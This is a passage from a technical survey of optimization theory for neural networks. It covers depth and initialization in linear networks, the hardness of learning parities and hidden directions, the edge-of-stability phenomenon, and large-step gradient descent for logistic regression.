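| 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 |

Du and Hu (2019) proved in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* that if the width exceeds a certain multiple of the depth, gradient descent from a Gaussian start needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps, where κ is the condition number of the input data. This is the same order as for a single layer. The required multiple grows with κ³, the rank of the data and the number of outputs.

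The proof tracks the tangent kernel matrix, as the proofs for wide networks do. In a deep linear network this matrix is a sum of k terms, one per layer, and each term contains the products of the layers before and after its own. When the layers are wide, these products barely distort the data. All the eigenvalues are then about k times those of a single layer, so the step size must be k times smaller, but the condition number stays about the same.

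With Gaussian initialization, a deep linear network needs width nearly proportional to its depth to train quickly. Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, proved that if every layer of a depth-k network has width at most of order k^(1−γ) for some γ > 0, then with probability at least 0.9, gradient descent spends a number of steps exponential in k^γ with the loss between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of a network that always outputs zero.

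### Orthogonal starting matrices

Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of any vector they multiply, and so do their products. Hu and colleagues proved that when the weight matrices start out orthogonal, the required width does not depend on depth, and gradient descent again takes on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps. In the proof, they show that the products stay close to length-preserving throughout training.

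In experiments on linear networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths up to 700, a sharp border separated the networks that had learned after 10,000 steps from those that had not. The minimum width needed to learn grew in proportion to depth with Gaussian initialization, but was about the same at every depth with orthogonal initialization.

Orthogonal initialization does not help when the width is 1. An orthogonal 1 × 1 matrix is 1 or −1, and Shamir notes that gradient descent with small steps can fail to converge if the product of the initial weights has the wrong sign.

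### Residual connections

A residual layer computes x + Wx instead of Wx. If W starts at zero in every layer, the signal initially passes through a network of any depth unchanged.

Starting the residual layers at zero is not enough on its own, because it is the same as starting the chain with every number at 1. In *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets*, Zou, Long and Gu (2020) therefore put the residual layers between random input and output layers that stay fixed during training. If the network is wider than a threshold that does not depend on depth, gradient descent takes on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps. The output layer can combine many neurons with either sign, so small changes in the hidden layers are enough to reach any target.

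Wu and colleagues instead started the last layer at zero and every other layer at the identity. In the chain of numbers, this means the last number starts at 0 and the others at 1. The square of each other number stays 1 above the square of the last, so the others never fall below 1, and the slope of the loss with respect to the last number is always at least |p − y| in size. The loss therefore satisfies the PL inequality with μ = 1 along the whole path. For k = 50 and target −1, a 100-fold drop in the loss takes about 22 steps of size 0.01. In the earlier table, the smallest number took 4 × 10¹⁸ steps of that size just to reach zero.

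Their theorem for matrices gives on the order of k³ log(1/ε) steps for any target, provided the data have κ = 1 and each layer is at least as wide as the input. The factor k³ comes from the small step size that the proof requires. In experiments, the number of steps grew roughly as √k for the target −I and in proportion to k for random targets.

The theorems compare as follows, without constants.

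| Starting weights | Width | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (Du and Hu) | proportional to depth | κ log(1/ε) |
| Gaussian (Hu and colleagues) | at most k^(1−γ) | at least exponential in k^γ |
| Orthogonal (Hu and colleagues) | independent of depth | κ log(1/ε) |
| Zero residual layers, random ends (Zou and colleagues) | independent of depth | κ log(1/ε) |
| Identity layers, last layer zero (Wu and colleagues) | at least the input dimension | k³ log(1/ε) |

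### Normalization and nonlinear networks

Residual layers with random weights can instead make the signal grow too large. If W has Gaussian entries of variance 1/m, each layer doubles the squared length of the signal on average, so 50 layers multiply it by about 10¹⁵. In a network of k layers, dividing Wx by √k reduces the total growth to (1 + 1/k)ᵏ, which is always below e. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) uses this scaling to describe training in the limit of infinite depth.

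Normalization counters the growth by rescaling the signal inside the network. Batch normalization, for example, gives each neuron's output a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over a batch of data. Orvieto and colleagues found that gradients in deep residual networks for images exploded if they removed either the residual connections or batch normalization, and vanished if they removed both.

The optimizer can also compensate for small slopes. RMSprop divides each slope by a running average of its recent size, so a slope of 10⁻¹⁴ produces a step about as long as a slope of 1 does. It trained a 500-layer image network without residual connections or normalization, while stochastic gradient descent stayed on the plateau. On the chain of numbers, adding noise sped up gradient descent, but it was still orders of magnitude slower than RMSprop.

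A good initialization can be enough to train a very deep nonlinear residual network. Wu and colleagues set the initial output weights of every residual block to zero and trained a 10,000-layer network on 1,000 images of clothing. With Xavier initialization, training diverged at 2,000 and 10,000 layers.

### Depth in recent work

Transformers, the networks behind language models, use both residual connections and normalization. In *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, Alekseev (2026) calculated how much gradients grow between layers at the start of training. With layer normalization before each block, they grow only as a power of the depth. Some newer designs replace normalization with a function similar to tanh, which makes gradients grow nearly exponentially with depth. This explains why these designs can be more sensitive to starting values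 and need careful tuning.

Stable gradients are not enough for a transformer to learn. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) describes *rank collapse*, in which the vectors that represent different words become more alike with each layer. Earlier work reviewed in the paper recommends choosing initial weights that avoid both rank collapse and badly scaled gradients.

Once residual connections and normalization are in place, the exact scale of the starting weights may matter little. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) reports that shrinking some of a transformer's starting weights with depth brought negligible improvement when the residual connections stayed unscaled.

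Depth may even speed up the later part of training. Watanabe and colleagues studied linear networks on problems where the loss of a one-layer model falls as 1/tᵖ with training time t. For p < 1, they proved that k layers raise the exponent to pk/(1 + p(k − 1)). With p = ½, the exponent is ½ for one layer, ⅔ for two and ¾ for three. Reducing the loss 100-fold then multiplies the training time by 10,000 with one layer, 1,000 with two and about 460 with three. The weights keep growing on these problems, and larger weights amplify the gradient. Bordelon and Pehlevan had predicted the same exponent at every depth.

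Time in the theorem is measured in the limit of infinitely small steps, so the theorem does not imply fewer steps. Larger weights also raise the curvature by at least the same factor, which lowers the largest stable step size. If gradient descent stays below that size, the two effects cancel, and the number of steps falls no faster than it does with one layer.

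## Hidden patterns that leave almost no slope

A long chain of multiplications can make the whole gradient tiny. In other problems the gradient may be large, but almost none of it depends on the right answer. The standard example is parity. Each input is a list of d random bits, labelled "odd" or "even" according to the number of ones in a fixed, unknown subset of the positions. If the subset is positions 1 and 3, then 10110 is even and 10010 is odd. The task is to predict the labels of new inputs from labelled examples.

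A few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the right subset. With 50 bits there are 19,600 subsets of size 3 and about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ of size 25. A wrong subset gives the right label on half of all inputs, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets. After 60 examples, the chance that any wrong subset of size 25 survives is about 1 in 10,000. The hard part is finding the right subset without checking them one by one.

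### The same gradient for every subset

If we write a one as −1 and a zero as +1, the label is the product of the hidden bits, which is +1 when the number of ones among them is even and −1 when it is odd. Labels from two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their product averages zero. In this sense, the 2ᵈ possible parities are perpendicular to one another in the space of functions of the input.

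Let p(x) be a network's prediction, h(x) the label and E the average over all inputs. The gradient of the average squared loss is

E[p∇p] − E[h∇p].

Only E[h∇p] depends on the hidden subset. For a single weight w, it is the component of the function ∂p/∂w along the axis h. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared components along all 2ᵈ axes add up to the average of (∂p/∂w)² over inputs, so the mean squared component is 1/2ᵈ of that average. Summing over the weights, the squared length of E[h∇p] is G²/2ᵈ when averaged over all axes, where G² is the average squared length of ∇p over inputs.

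In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved more generally that if the target is drawn at random from N perpendicular functions, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/N. This bound holds at every point on the loss surface and for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help.

For 50 bits, the useful part of the gradient has a typical length of at most G/140 if the subset has 3 bits and G/11,000,000 if it has 25. A gradient estimated from n examples has an error of about G/√n, so the useful part stands out only after about 19,600 examples for the 3-bit subset and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for the 25-bit subset. Processing the larger number would take about four years at a million examples per second.

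Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained ReLU networks on random parities. The networks were wide enough to represent any parity, but at around 30 bits they did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

The bound for parities assumes that all inputs are equally likely. If instead only one bit in 50 is a one, each bit in a hidden subset of size 25 has a correlation of 0.11 with the label and every other bit has none, so simple averages over a few thousand examples reveal the subset. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the bound to targets that are only nearly pairwise independent and to any regular loss, with the same exception for carefully chosen inputs.

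### Small subsets and a long plateau

Gradient descent can find the hidden subset if its size, k, is small. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on parities with 10, 20 or 30 bits and hidden subsets of 2, 3 or 4. With batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, stochastic gradient descent reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs, for at least one of four step sizes. Several networks also solved the case of 3 hidden bits among 50. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the total number of bits, d, with an exponent proportional to k, although the exponent rose for larger d.

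In most kinds of network, accuracy stayed at chance for most of the run and then jumped to 100 percent. During the plateau, the weights on the hidden bits grew steadily, and the loss fell only when they exceeded all the others. Two other results also suggest that the networks were not searching blindly. A blind search sometimes succeeds right away, but none of a million runs finished unusually early. Making the networks very wide also did not speed up the search, although making many independent guesses would have.

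The cause of this growth is easiest to see in a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1 and whose loss is minus the label times the output. Up to sign, the slope in weight i is the average over all inputs of the label times xᵢ, with zero in its place when the sum of the bits is not positive. If i is in the hidden subset, the label times xᵢ is the product of the other k − 1 hidden bits. Otherwise, it is a product of k + 1 bits. The sign of the sum correlates slightly with such products, and less with longer ones. With 51 bits, the slopes have the following sizes.

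| Hidden bits k | Slope for a hidden bit | Slope for any other bit | Examples for the noise to fall to the hidden bits' slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.000073 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 0.000073 | 0.0000081 | 93 million |

In general, the number of examples needed grows as dᵏ⁻¹. A large enough batch reveals the hidden bits after a single step, so the step count alone understates the computation required. Wider networks can learn from less precise gradients. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) reports that one neuron needs gradients accurate to about d^(−(k−1)/2), whereas a network of about dᵏ⁻¹ neurons can identify the subset from a single gradient of fixed precision.

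Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that a small network can learn k-sparse parities from about dᵏ⁻¹ examples. Their method uses only the sign of each slope, and the number of neurons grows exponentially with k but does not grow with d.

### One hidden direction

The hidden pattern can also be a direction. Suppose the input x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is g(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector and g is a function of one variable. A single neuron has a unit weight vector w, and its overlap with the hidden direction is m = u·w. A random start gives an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000.

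The loss averaged over all inputs depends only on m, and near m = 0 it is a constant minus a multiple of mᵏ. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, call k the *information exponent*. For a typical neuron, k depends on the lowest-degree polynomial with which g is correlated. For g(z) = z³ the exponent is 1, because the average of z·g(z) is 3, which is nonzero. For g(z) = z³ − 3z that average is 3 − 3 = 0, and the exponent is 3.

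When each step uses one new example, the step count can be estimated by comparing the slope with the noise. At the start, the slope in m is about d^(−(k−1)/2), while the noise is about 1 in each of the d directions. After T steps of size η, the slope moves w towards u by about Tηd^(−(k−1)/2), and the noise moves w by about η√(Td). To keep the noise from swamping w, which has length 1, η can be at most about 1/√(Td). The movement towards u must also be at least as large as the initial overlap of 1/√d. With the largest allowed η, this requires T to be at least about dᵏ⁻¹.

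| Information exponent k | Example of g(z) | Order of the step count | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z³ | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | z² | d log d | 6,900 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |

Ben Arous and colleagues proved these orders, up to logarithmic factors. Once the overlap is no longer tiny, about d more examples are enough to finish, so for k of 2 or more the initial search takes up almost all the training.

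Noise in the gradients causes much of the delay. With exact gradients, m grows at a rate proportional to mᵏ⁻¹, like the numbers in the chain of multiplications. Gradient descent would leave the plateau after a time of order √d for k = 3 and d for k = 4.

The proof by Ben Arous and colleagues assumes that w is reset to length 1 after every step, which ordinary training does not do. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves the lower bound of about dᵏ⁻¹ steps without this reset. Its theorem also covers deep networks, as long as rare, very large gradients do not dominate.

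For the label sin(u·x), with u of length √d, two-layer networks of any polynomial width provably make almost no progress within exp(d^(1/3)) steps. This remains true even if the neurons compute sines. The noise moves the weights like a random walk, and the slope is too weak to direct them. The label oscillates as u·x grows, much as a parity alternates as the number of ones grows.

### Staircases

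Hidden bits can be far easier to find one after another than all at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets that depend on the same four unknown bits among d:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄.

In the longer formula, z₁ alone is correlated with the label, so the network finds it quickly. Once the network's response depends on z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ easy to find, and the later terms expose the remaining bits in the same way. Training takes about d steps. The single product has no shorter terms to learn first, so the network needs about d³ steps to find all four bits together. For d = 100, that is about a million steps instead of 100.

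The *leap* of a target is the largest number of new bits that any one term adds, when the terms are listed in the order that makes this number smallest. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that a target with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps, or about d steps if L = 1. They proved a version of this for certain targets with Gaussian inputs, using two-layer networks trained one layer at a time.

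They also trained 300 neurons on 100 bits with the target

z₁ + z₁z₂⋯z₅ + z₁z₂⋯z₉ + z₁z₂⋯z₁₄.

The terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits. The error fell in stages, with a plateau at a saddle before each new group of bits.

By this rule, adding a term to a target can make it easier to learn. A product of six bits takes about d⁵ steps, which is 10¹⁰ for d = 100. If the target also contains the product of the first three bits, it takes about d² steps, or 10,000.

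### Using each example twice

The step counts above assume that every example is new. With the squared loss, the label y then appears in the gradient only multiplied by a function of the input. A second step on the same example changes this. If w starts at zero, the first step moves it by a multiple of y·x, so the neuron's response to x at the second step depends on y, and the second gradient contains powers of y such as y³.

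For the label y = z³ − 3z, where z = u·x, the average of y·z is 0, but the average of y³·z is 324, so the average of y³·x points along the hidden direction u. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) tested this target with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples. Two steps on the same batch gave a clear overlap with u, while training on a new batch at each step gave none.

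Reuse is less effective when g is even, as z⁴ − 6z² + 3 is. Every function of the label is then also even in z, so it has no correlation with z. Dandi and colleagues proved that no fixed number of steps on a batch whose size is proportional to d then finds the direction.

The *generative exponent* is the lowest information exponent achievable by transforming the label, and for polynomials it is at most 2. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proves that a form of stochastic gradient descent that reuses batches learns any polynomial g with about d examples and d steps, apart from logarithmic factors. No method can succeed with fewer than about d examples. For the target with information exponent 4, this replaces d³ with roughly d. The result also disproved a conjecture of Abbe and colleagues that reusing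 data could do no better than d^(leap/2).

Reusing a sample x helps only if the step size η is large enough. The squared length of x is about d, so the first step changes the neuron's next response to x appreciably only if η is around 1/d. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, proved that with a much smaller first step, the information exponent again sets the count. They also showed how to lower the count without reuse, by updating the output layer before the hidden layer and with a different step size. This puts y² into the hidden layer's gradient, which is enough for z³ − 3z. Earlier work they cite achieves a similar reduction by replacing the squared loss.

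### Supplying the intermediate steps

More informative labels help with parity, but transforming the existing label does not. The label takes only two values, so any function of it is the same label rescaled and shifted.

Suppose the training data include the parity of each pair of hidden bits, then of each group of four, and so on up to the whole subset. Each label depends on only two earlier values, and 50 bits form only 1,225 pairs. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that with these labels a simple recurrent network learns the parity of d/2 hidden bits out of d in polynomially many steps. Without the intermediate labels, gradient methods need exponentially many steps.

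A transformer can learn to write out such steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer learns one level of the tree of groups per gradient step, given more than about d² examples. It therefore needs five gradient steps for 32 hidden bits.

*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) reports that transformers learned parities of 50, 75 and 90 hidden bits among 100 from examples with worked steps. For 50 hidden bits, there are about 10²⁹ possible subsets. When the steps always came in the same order, the number of examples needed for 95 percent accuracy hardly depended on the number of hidden bits. When the order varied, it grew almost in proportion to that number.

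In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained on only the final answers to a parity task reached 66 percent accuracy on inputs of length 8 and stayed at chance on longer ones. Those trained on written steps were perfect at every length from 8 to 256, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased the steps.

Two theorems show that a transformer can learn with written steps and then answer without them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves this for a transformer with log₂k layers, which learns in log₂k stages. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer, using a training schedule that removes the steps one at a time.

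### Limits on gradient methods and on all efficient methods

For parity with error-free labels, the exponential bounds limit only certain methods. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 about which positions belong to the subset. Gaussian elimination solves these equations with about d examples and d³ operations (125,000 operations for 50 bits), whatever the size of the subset.

The bounds apply to *statistical query* methods, which receive only averages over the data, each with a small error. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses parities to show that for ReLU networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs, some targets take full-batch gradient descent more than polynomially many steps. This result does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which uses individual examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*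 (2020) constructs a starting network from which stochastic gradient descent with small batches learns parities in polynomial time. Nobody would use such a network in practice, but its existence explains why Barzilai and Shamir avoided statistical queries in their proof.

Gaussian elimination fails if a small random fraction of the labels is wrong. Researchers believe that every method then needs a number of operations that grows as d to a power proportional to k, and several cryptographic schemes depend on this. Barak and colleagues found that networks could still learn 3 hidden bits among 50 with 49 percent of the labels flipped, so the networks were not using Gaussian elimination.

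| Problem | Order of the bound | Methods it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of any subset, correct labels | exponential in d | statistical queries |
| Parity of k bits, some wrong labels | d to a power proportional to k | all efficient methods (conjecture) |
| One direction, information exponent k ≥ 3 | dᵏ⁻¹ examples | stochastic gradient descent on new examples |
| One direction, generative exponent k* > 2 | d^(k*/2) examples | statistical queries and low-degree polynomials |

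Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved the bound for the generative exponent in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024). The bound covers low-degree polynomial methods, which compute simple polynomials of the data and need not follow any gradient, so it suggests that changing the optimiser would not remove the difficulty. It does not cover every efficient method; Gaussian elimination, for example, is excluded.

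*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that when labels are very noisy, efficient methods can need far more data than the information limit requires, even for targets with a low generative exponent. Other tasks are hard even with perfect labels. Wies and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are tasks on which no polynomial-time learner beats chance when trained only on the final answers, although a neural network learns them in polynomially many steps when trained on intermediate labels.

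## Training at step sizes the theory forbids

Most of the step counts so far assume a step size below 2/L, where L bounds the curvature. Above that limit, gradient descent diverges on a quadratic bowl, but it usually does not on neural networks. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that the largest curvature rises during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays there while the loss keeps falling.

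Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons, trained on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset. Each step used the gradient over all 5,000 images, so there was no sampling noise. They tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. With η = 2/600, the sharpness rose almost throughout training but stayed below the limit of 600. They call this rise *progressive sharpening*.

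With η = 0.01, the sharpness limit is 200. Once the sharpness reached it, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little farther each time, and after about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. On a bowl that is too steep, the swings would have kept growing and the run would have diverged. Here the loss started to fall again, with many small rises on the way, and the sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of training, a regime called the *edge of stability*.

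A further experiment shows that the step size limits the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness settled at 200, then cut the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately rose again and stopped near 300.

Training is slow at step sizes small enough to avoid the edge of stability. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the small network needed 3,700 steps at a stable step size and 1,000 at a larger one. The slowdown can be much greater in standard networks. In a VGG image classifier trained with steps so small that the path was practically continuous, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the stability limit along that whole path, the step size must be under 0.0009, about 350 times smaller than the starting sharpness would allow.

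### How far the finding extends

Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. The effect of width fits the linear approximation of very wide networks, in which the curvature hardly changes. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually drops late in training because the loss flattens as predictions become confident. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that progressive sharpening happens only if the initial sharpness is below the level at which it would stabilise.

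With heavy-ball momentum, the sharpness settles at 2(1 + β)/η, the limit for that method on a bowl. For η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, that is 380. With Adam and RMSprop, the sharpness after preconditioning hovers at the limit. In *Mirror Descent at the Edge of Stability*, Wang and Garg (2026) found similar behaviour in mirror descent, which generalises gradient descent by measuring distances differently. The sharpness, measured in a matching way, hovers slightly above 2/η. But in the experiments of *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), this hovering disappeared with Muon, a newer optimiser whose preconditioner mixes different weights.

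In stochastic gradient descent, sharpness does not settle at any fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. The 2021 finding therefore applies directly only to full-batch training, which practitioners almost never use for neural networks.

### Why the run does not diverge

On a bowl, the curvature is the same everywhere. On other surfaces, the swings can push the path towards places with less curvature. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* illustrates this with the loss

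f(x, y) = e⁻ˣy².

The surface is a valley with its floor along the x-axis, and the walls become less steep as x grows. The curvature across the floor is 2e⁻ˣ. One step of gradient descent gives

x ← x + ηe⁻ˣy² and y ← (1 − 2ηe⁻ˣ)y.

With η = 1, the curvature limit is 2, so the swings in y grow wherever x is negative. But every swing also increases x. The table shows a run that starts at (−0.1, 0.1).

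| Step | x | y | Curvature across the floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | 0.100 | 2.21 | 0.011 |
| 2 | −0.073 | 0.144 | 2.15 | 0.022 |
| 4 | −0.022 | 0.182 | 2.04 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.012 | −0.191 | 1.98 | 0.036 |
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.186 | 1.91 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 0.107 | 0.142 | 1.80 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.087 | 1.74 | 0.007 |

The loss more than triples in five steps. By then the swings have carried the path to flatter ground, where they shrink.

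Damian, Nichani and Lee, in *Self-Stabilization*, explained the general case with third derivatives. Suppose the weights swing around a centre c along the sharpest direction u, and let a be the current displacement. If S is the sharpness at the centre, the gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇f(c + au) ≈ ∇f(c) + aSu + ½a²∇S.

The first term is the slope at the centre. The second points along u and changes sign with a, so it produces the swings. The third contains the gradient of the sharpness, which is a third derivative of the loss. It has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so its contributions to successive steps add up instead of cancelling. Each step also moves the weights toward lower sharpness, by an amount that grows with the square of the swing.

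Together, the terms produce a cycle. Ordinary descent raises the sharpness above 2/η, and the swings start to grow. The third term has almost no effect until the swings are large, when it quickly pulls the sharpness below 2/η and the swings die down. Descent then raises the sharpness again. The valley in the table goes through only half of this cycle because nothing there pushes x back towards the steep end.

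Often several curvatures reach 2/η together. The weights then oscillate in several directions at once, and the oscillations affect each other, sometimes chaotically.

### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this complexity by describing only the average path. Averaged over many swings, a is zero, so the second term of the gradient vanishes. The third remains, because the average of a² is some positive number σ². The centre then moves according to

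dc/dt = −η(∇f + ½σ²∇S).

To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only one value of σ² makes the downward pull on the sharpness exactly cancel its natural rise:

σ² = −2(∇S·∇f)/‖∇S‖².

Substituting this value removes the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness, so the centre moves along the boundary of the region where S ≤ 2/η. This *central flow* becomes ordinary continuous descent when the sharpness is below 2/η. A more general version handles several directions at once.

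The loss along the central flow always falls. The measured loss is higher, by about σ²/η on average, because the weights oscillate across the valley instead of staying on its floor. The measured loss can therefore go up and down while the loss along the central flow falls steadily.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues compared the central flow with real training runs. In one run, which trained a vision transformer (an image classifier built like a language model), one curvature reached the limit at about step 2,900 and a second at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout, while continuous descent without the correction drifted away. The central flow also predicted the size of the swings in each direction, although the individual swings looked erratic. Its predictions held for several architectures but became less accurate with larger step sizes. Errors from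 large spikes and from higher derivatives were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

The derivation is informal, so these experiments are its main support. Damian, Nichani and Lee had earlier proved a closely related result, under conditions on the path, for the case where only one direction is at the limit.

### The accounts of 2026

The central flow takes it as given that the sharpness stops at 2/η. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, replaces this assumption with an equation for the size of the swings:

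da/dt = (S − 2/η)a.

Here one step of gradient descent corresponds to a time of η. A second equation turns the swing towards the sharpest direction, and a third moves the centre by the average of the gradients at the two ends of the swing. The sharpness then settles at 2/η without a constraint. Edge Flow also reproduces the first overshoot, when the sharpness rises past the limit and the loss spikes. The central flow smooths this overshoot away. At its coarsest setting, simulating Edge Flow takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent, whereas the central flow requires eigenvectors of the Hessian and a matrix problem at every step.

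Marion also criticised *rod flow*, another model from 2026, which treats two successive points as the ends of a moving rod. Its original rule for the length of the rod did not capture the onset of the edge of stability correctly. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, corrected the rule in November and showed that rod flow and the central flow both follow from one function of two points, which Litman had introduced:

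f(w) + f(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

This function is stationary exactly when a gradient step from w leads to w′ and the next step leads back to w. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, had identified three time scales: the swing changes sign at every step, its size rises and falls more slowly, and the centre drifts more slowly still. Rod flow averages out only the changes of sign, while the central flow also averages out the changes in size, so the two are compatible descriptions of the same run. Regis and Chewi also derived versions for momentum and Adam.

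Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proves that gradient descent can converge at a step size where classical theory guarantees nothing. The proof covers losses whose minima form a smooth surface with positive curvature in every perpendicular direction, with η exactly 2 divided by the sharpness at one of these minima. Gradient descent started near that minimum converges to the surface if the third and fourth derivatives keep the swings bounded and the sharpness changes along the surface, so that the path can drift to a flatter minimum.

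For losses of the form l(ab), *Product-Stability* calculates the sharpness at which the drift ends. With l(z) = ln cosh z, it is about 2/η − 1.5η, or 19.85 for η = 0.1, just below the limit of 2/η = 20.

These accounts describe what happens once the sharpness reaches the limit, but none explains progressive sharpening, the tendency of ordinary descent on a neural network to keep raising the sharpness. Experiments also suggest that the minima of real networks satisfy the first condition, but Gan does not explain why they should.

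### Logistic regression: large steps finish sooner

For logistic regression, theorems show how many steps a large step size saves. The task is to separate two classes with a plane. Multiplying each input by its label, +1 or −1, gives vectors z₁, …, z_n. The weights w classify example i correctly if w·zᵢ is positive, and the loss is the average of ln(1 + exp(−w·zᵢ)). Suppose the inputs have length at most 1 and some plane separates the classes with margin γ, meaning that every example is at least γ from it on the correct side.

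The loss is convex but has no minimum. It approaches zero only as w grows without limit in a separating direction, and the curvature shrinks as the loss falls. A step size that is unstable at the start can therefore be stable later.

For the two examples z₁ = (0.2, 0.8) and z₂ = (0.2, −0.4), 2/L is about 20. Gradient descent starts at w = 0 with η = 100, and the loss changes as follows.

| Step | Loss |
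|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 2.97 |
| 4 | 0.0088 |
| 5 | 0.0074 |

Each of the first three steps corrects one example and misclassifies the other, but also adds to the first weight, which helps both. By the fourth step, that weight is large enough to classify both correctly. Gradient descent with η = 10, close to the textbook choice of 1/L, takes about 300 steps to reach the same loss.

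Once the loss is at most 1/η, where η is the step size, it never rises again, and after t further steps it is at most about 1/(ηt). How long the unstable phase before that could last was an open question until 2024, when Wu and co-authors proved a bound of about η steps. In a run of 2,000 steps with η = 1,000, the unstable phase may take half the steps, and the other half bring the loss to about 10⁻⁶. With a step size near 1, the loss after 2,000 steps is about 1/2,000. In general, large steps reach loss ε in about 1/√ε steps instead of 1/ε.

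Crawshaw and Liu later showed that, for two-dimensional inputs, the unstable phase does not get longer as η grows. Gradient descent with a large enough step size can therefore reach any target loss in a number of steps that does not depend on the target. They conjectured that this is true in every dimension.

In October 2026, Gong and Li proved in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that in any dimension the phase lasts at most a constant times a power of ln η. Setting η = 1/ε then gives a step count that is a power of ln(1/ε). Wen, Wen and Teng (2026) showed in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* that for a fixed number of examples n in d dimensions, the best possible exponent is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2, so the conjecture fails whenever both n and d are at least 3. The table leaves out constants, which depend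 on the data, and assumes at least as many examples as dimensions.

| Step size | Order of the step count | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the classical limit | 1/ε | 1,000,000 | 10¹² |
| Large, bound of 2024 | 1/√ε | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Large, three dimensions | ln(1/ε) | 14 | 28 |
| Large, four dimensions | ln²(1/ε) | 190 | 760 |
| Large, five dimensions | ln³(1/ε) | 2,600 | 21,000 |

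The logarithms come from examples with a large positive w·zᵢ. Such an example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, but steps that correct other examples can slowly reduce its w·zᵢ until it contributes again. Wen and colleagues built data on which this happens about ln η times, and each additional interacting example multiplies the length of the unstable phase by another ln η.

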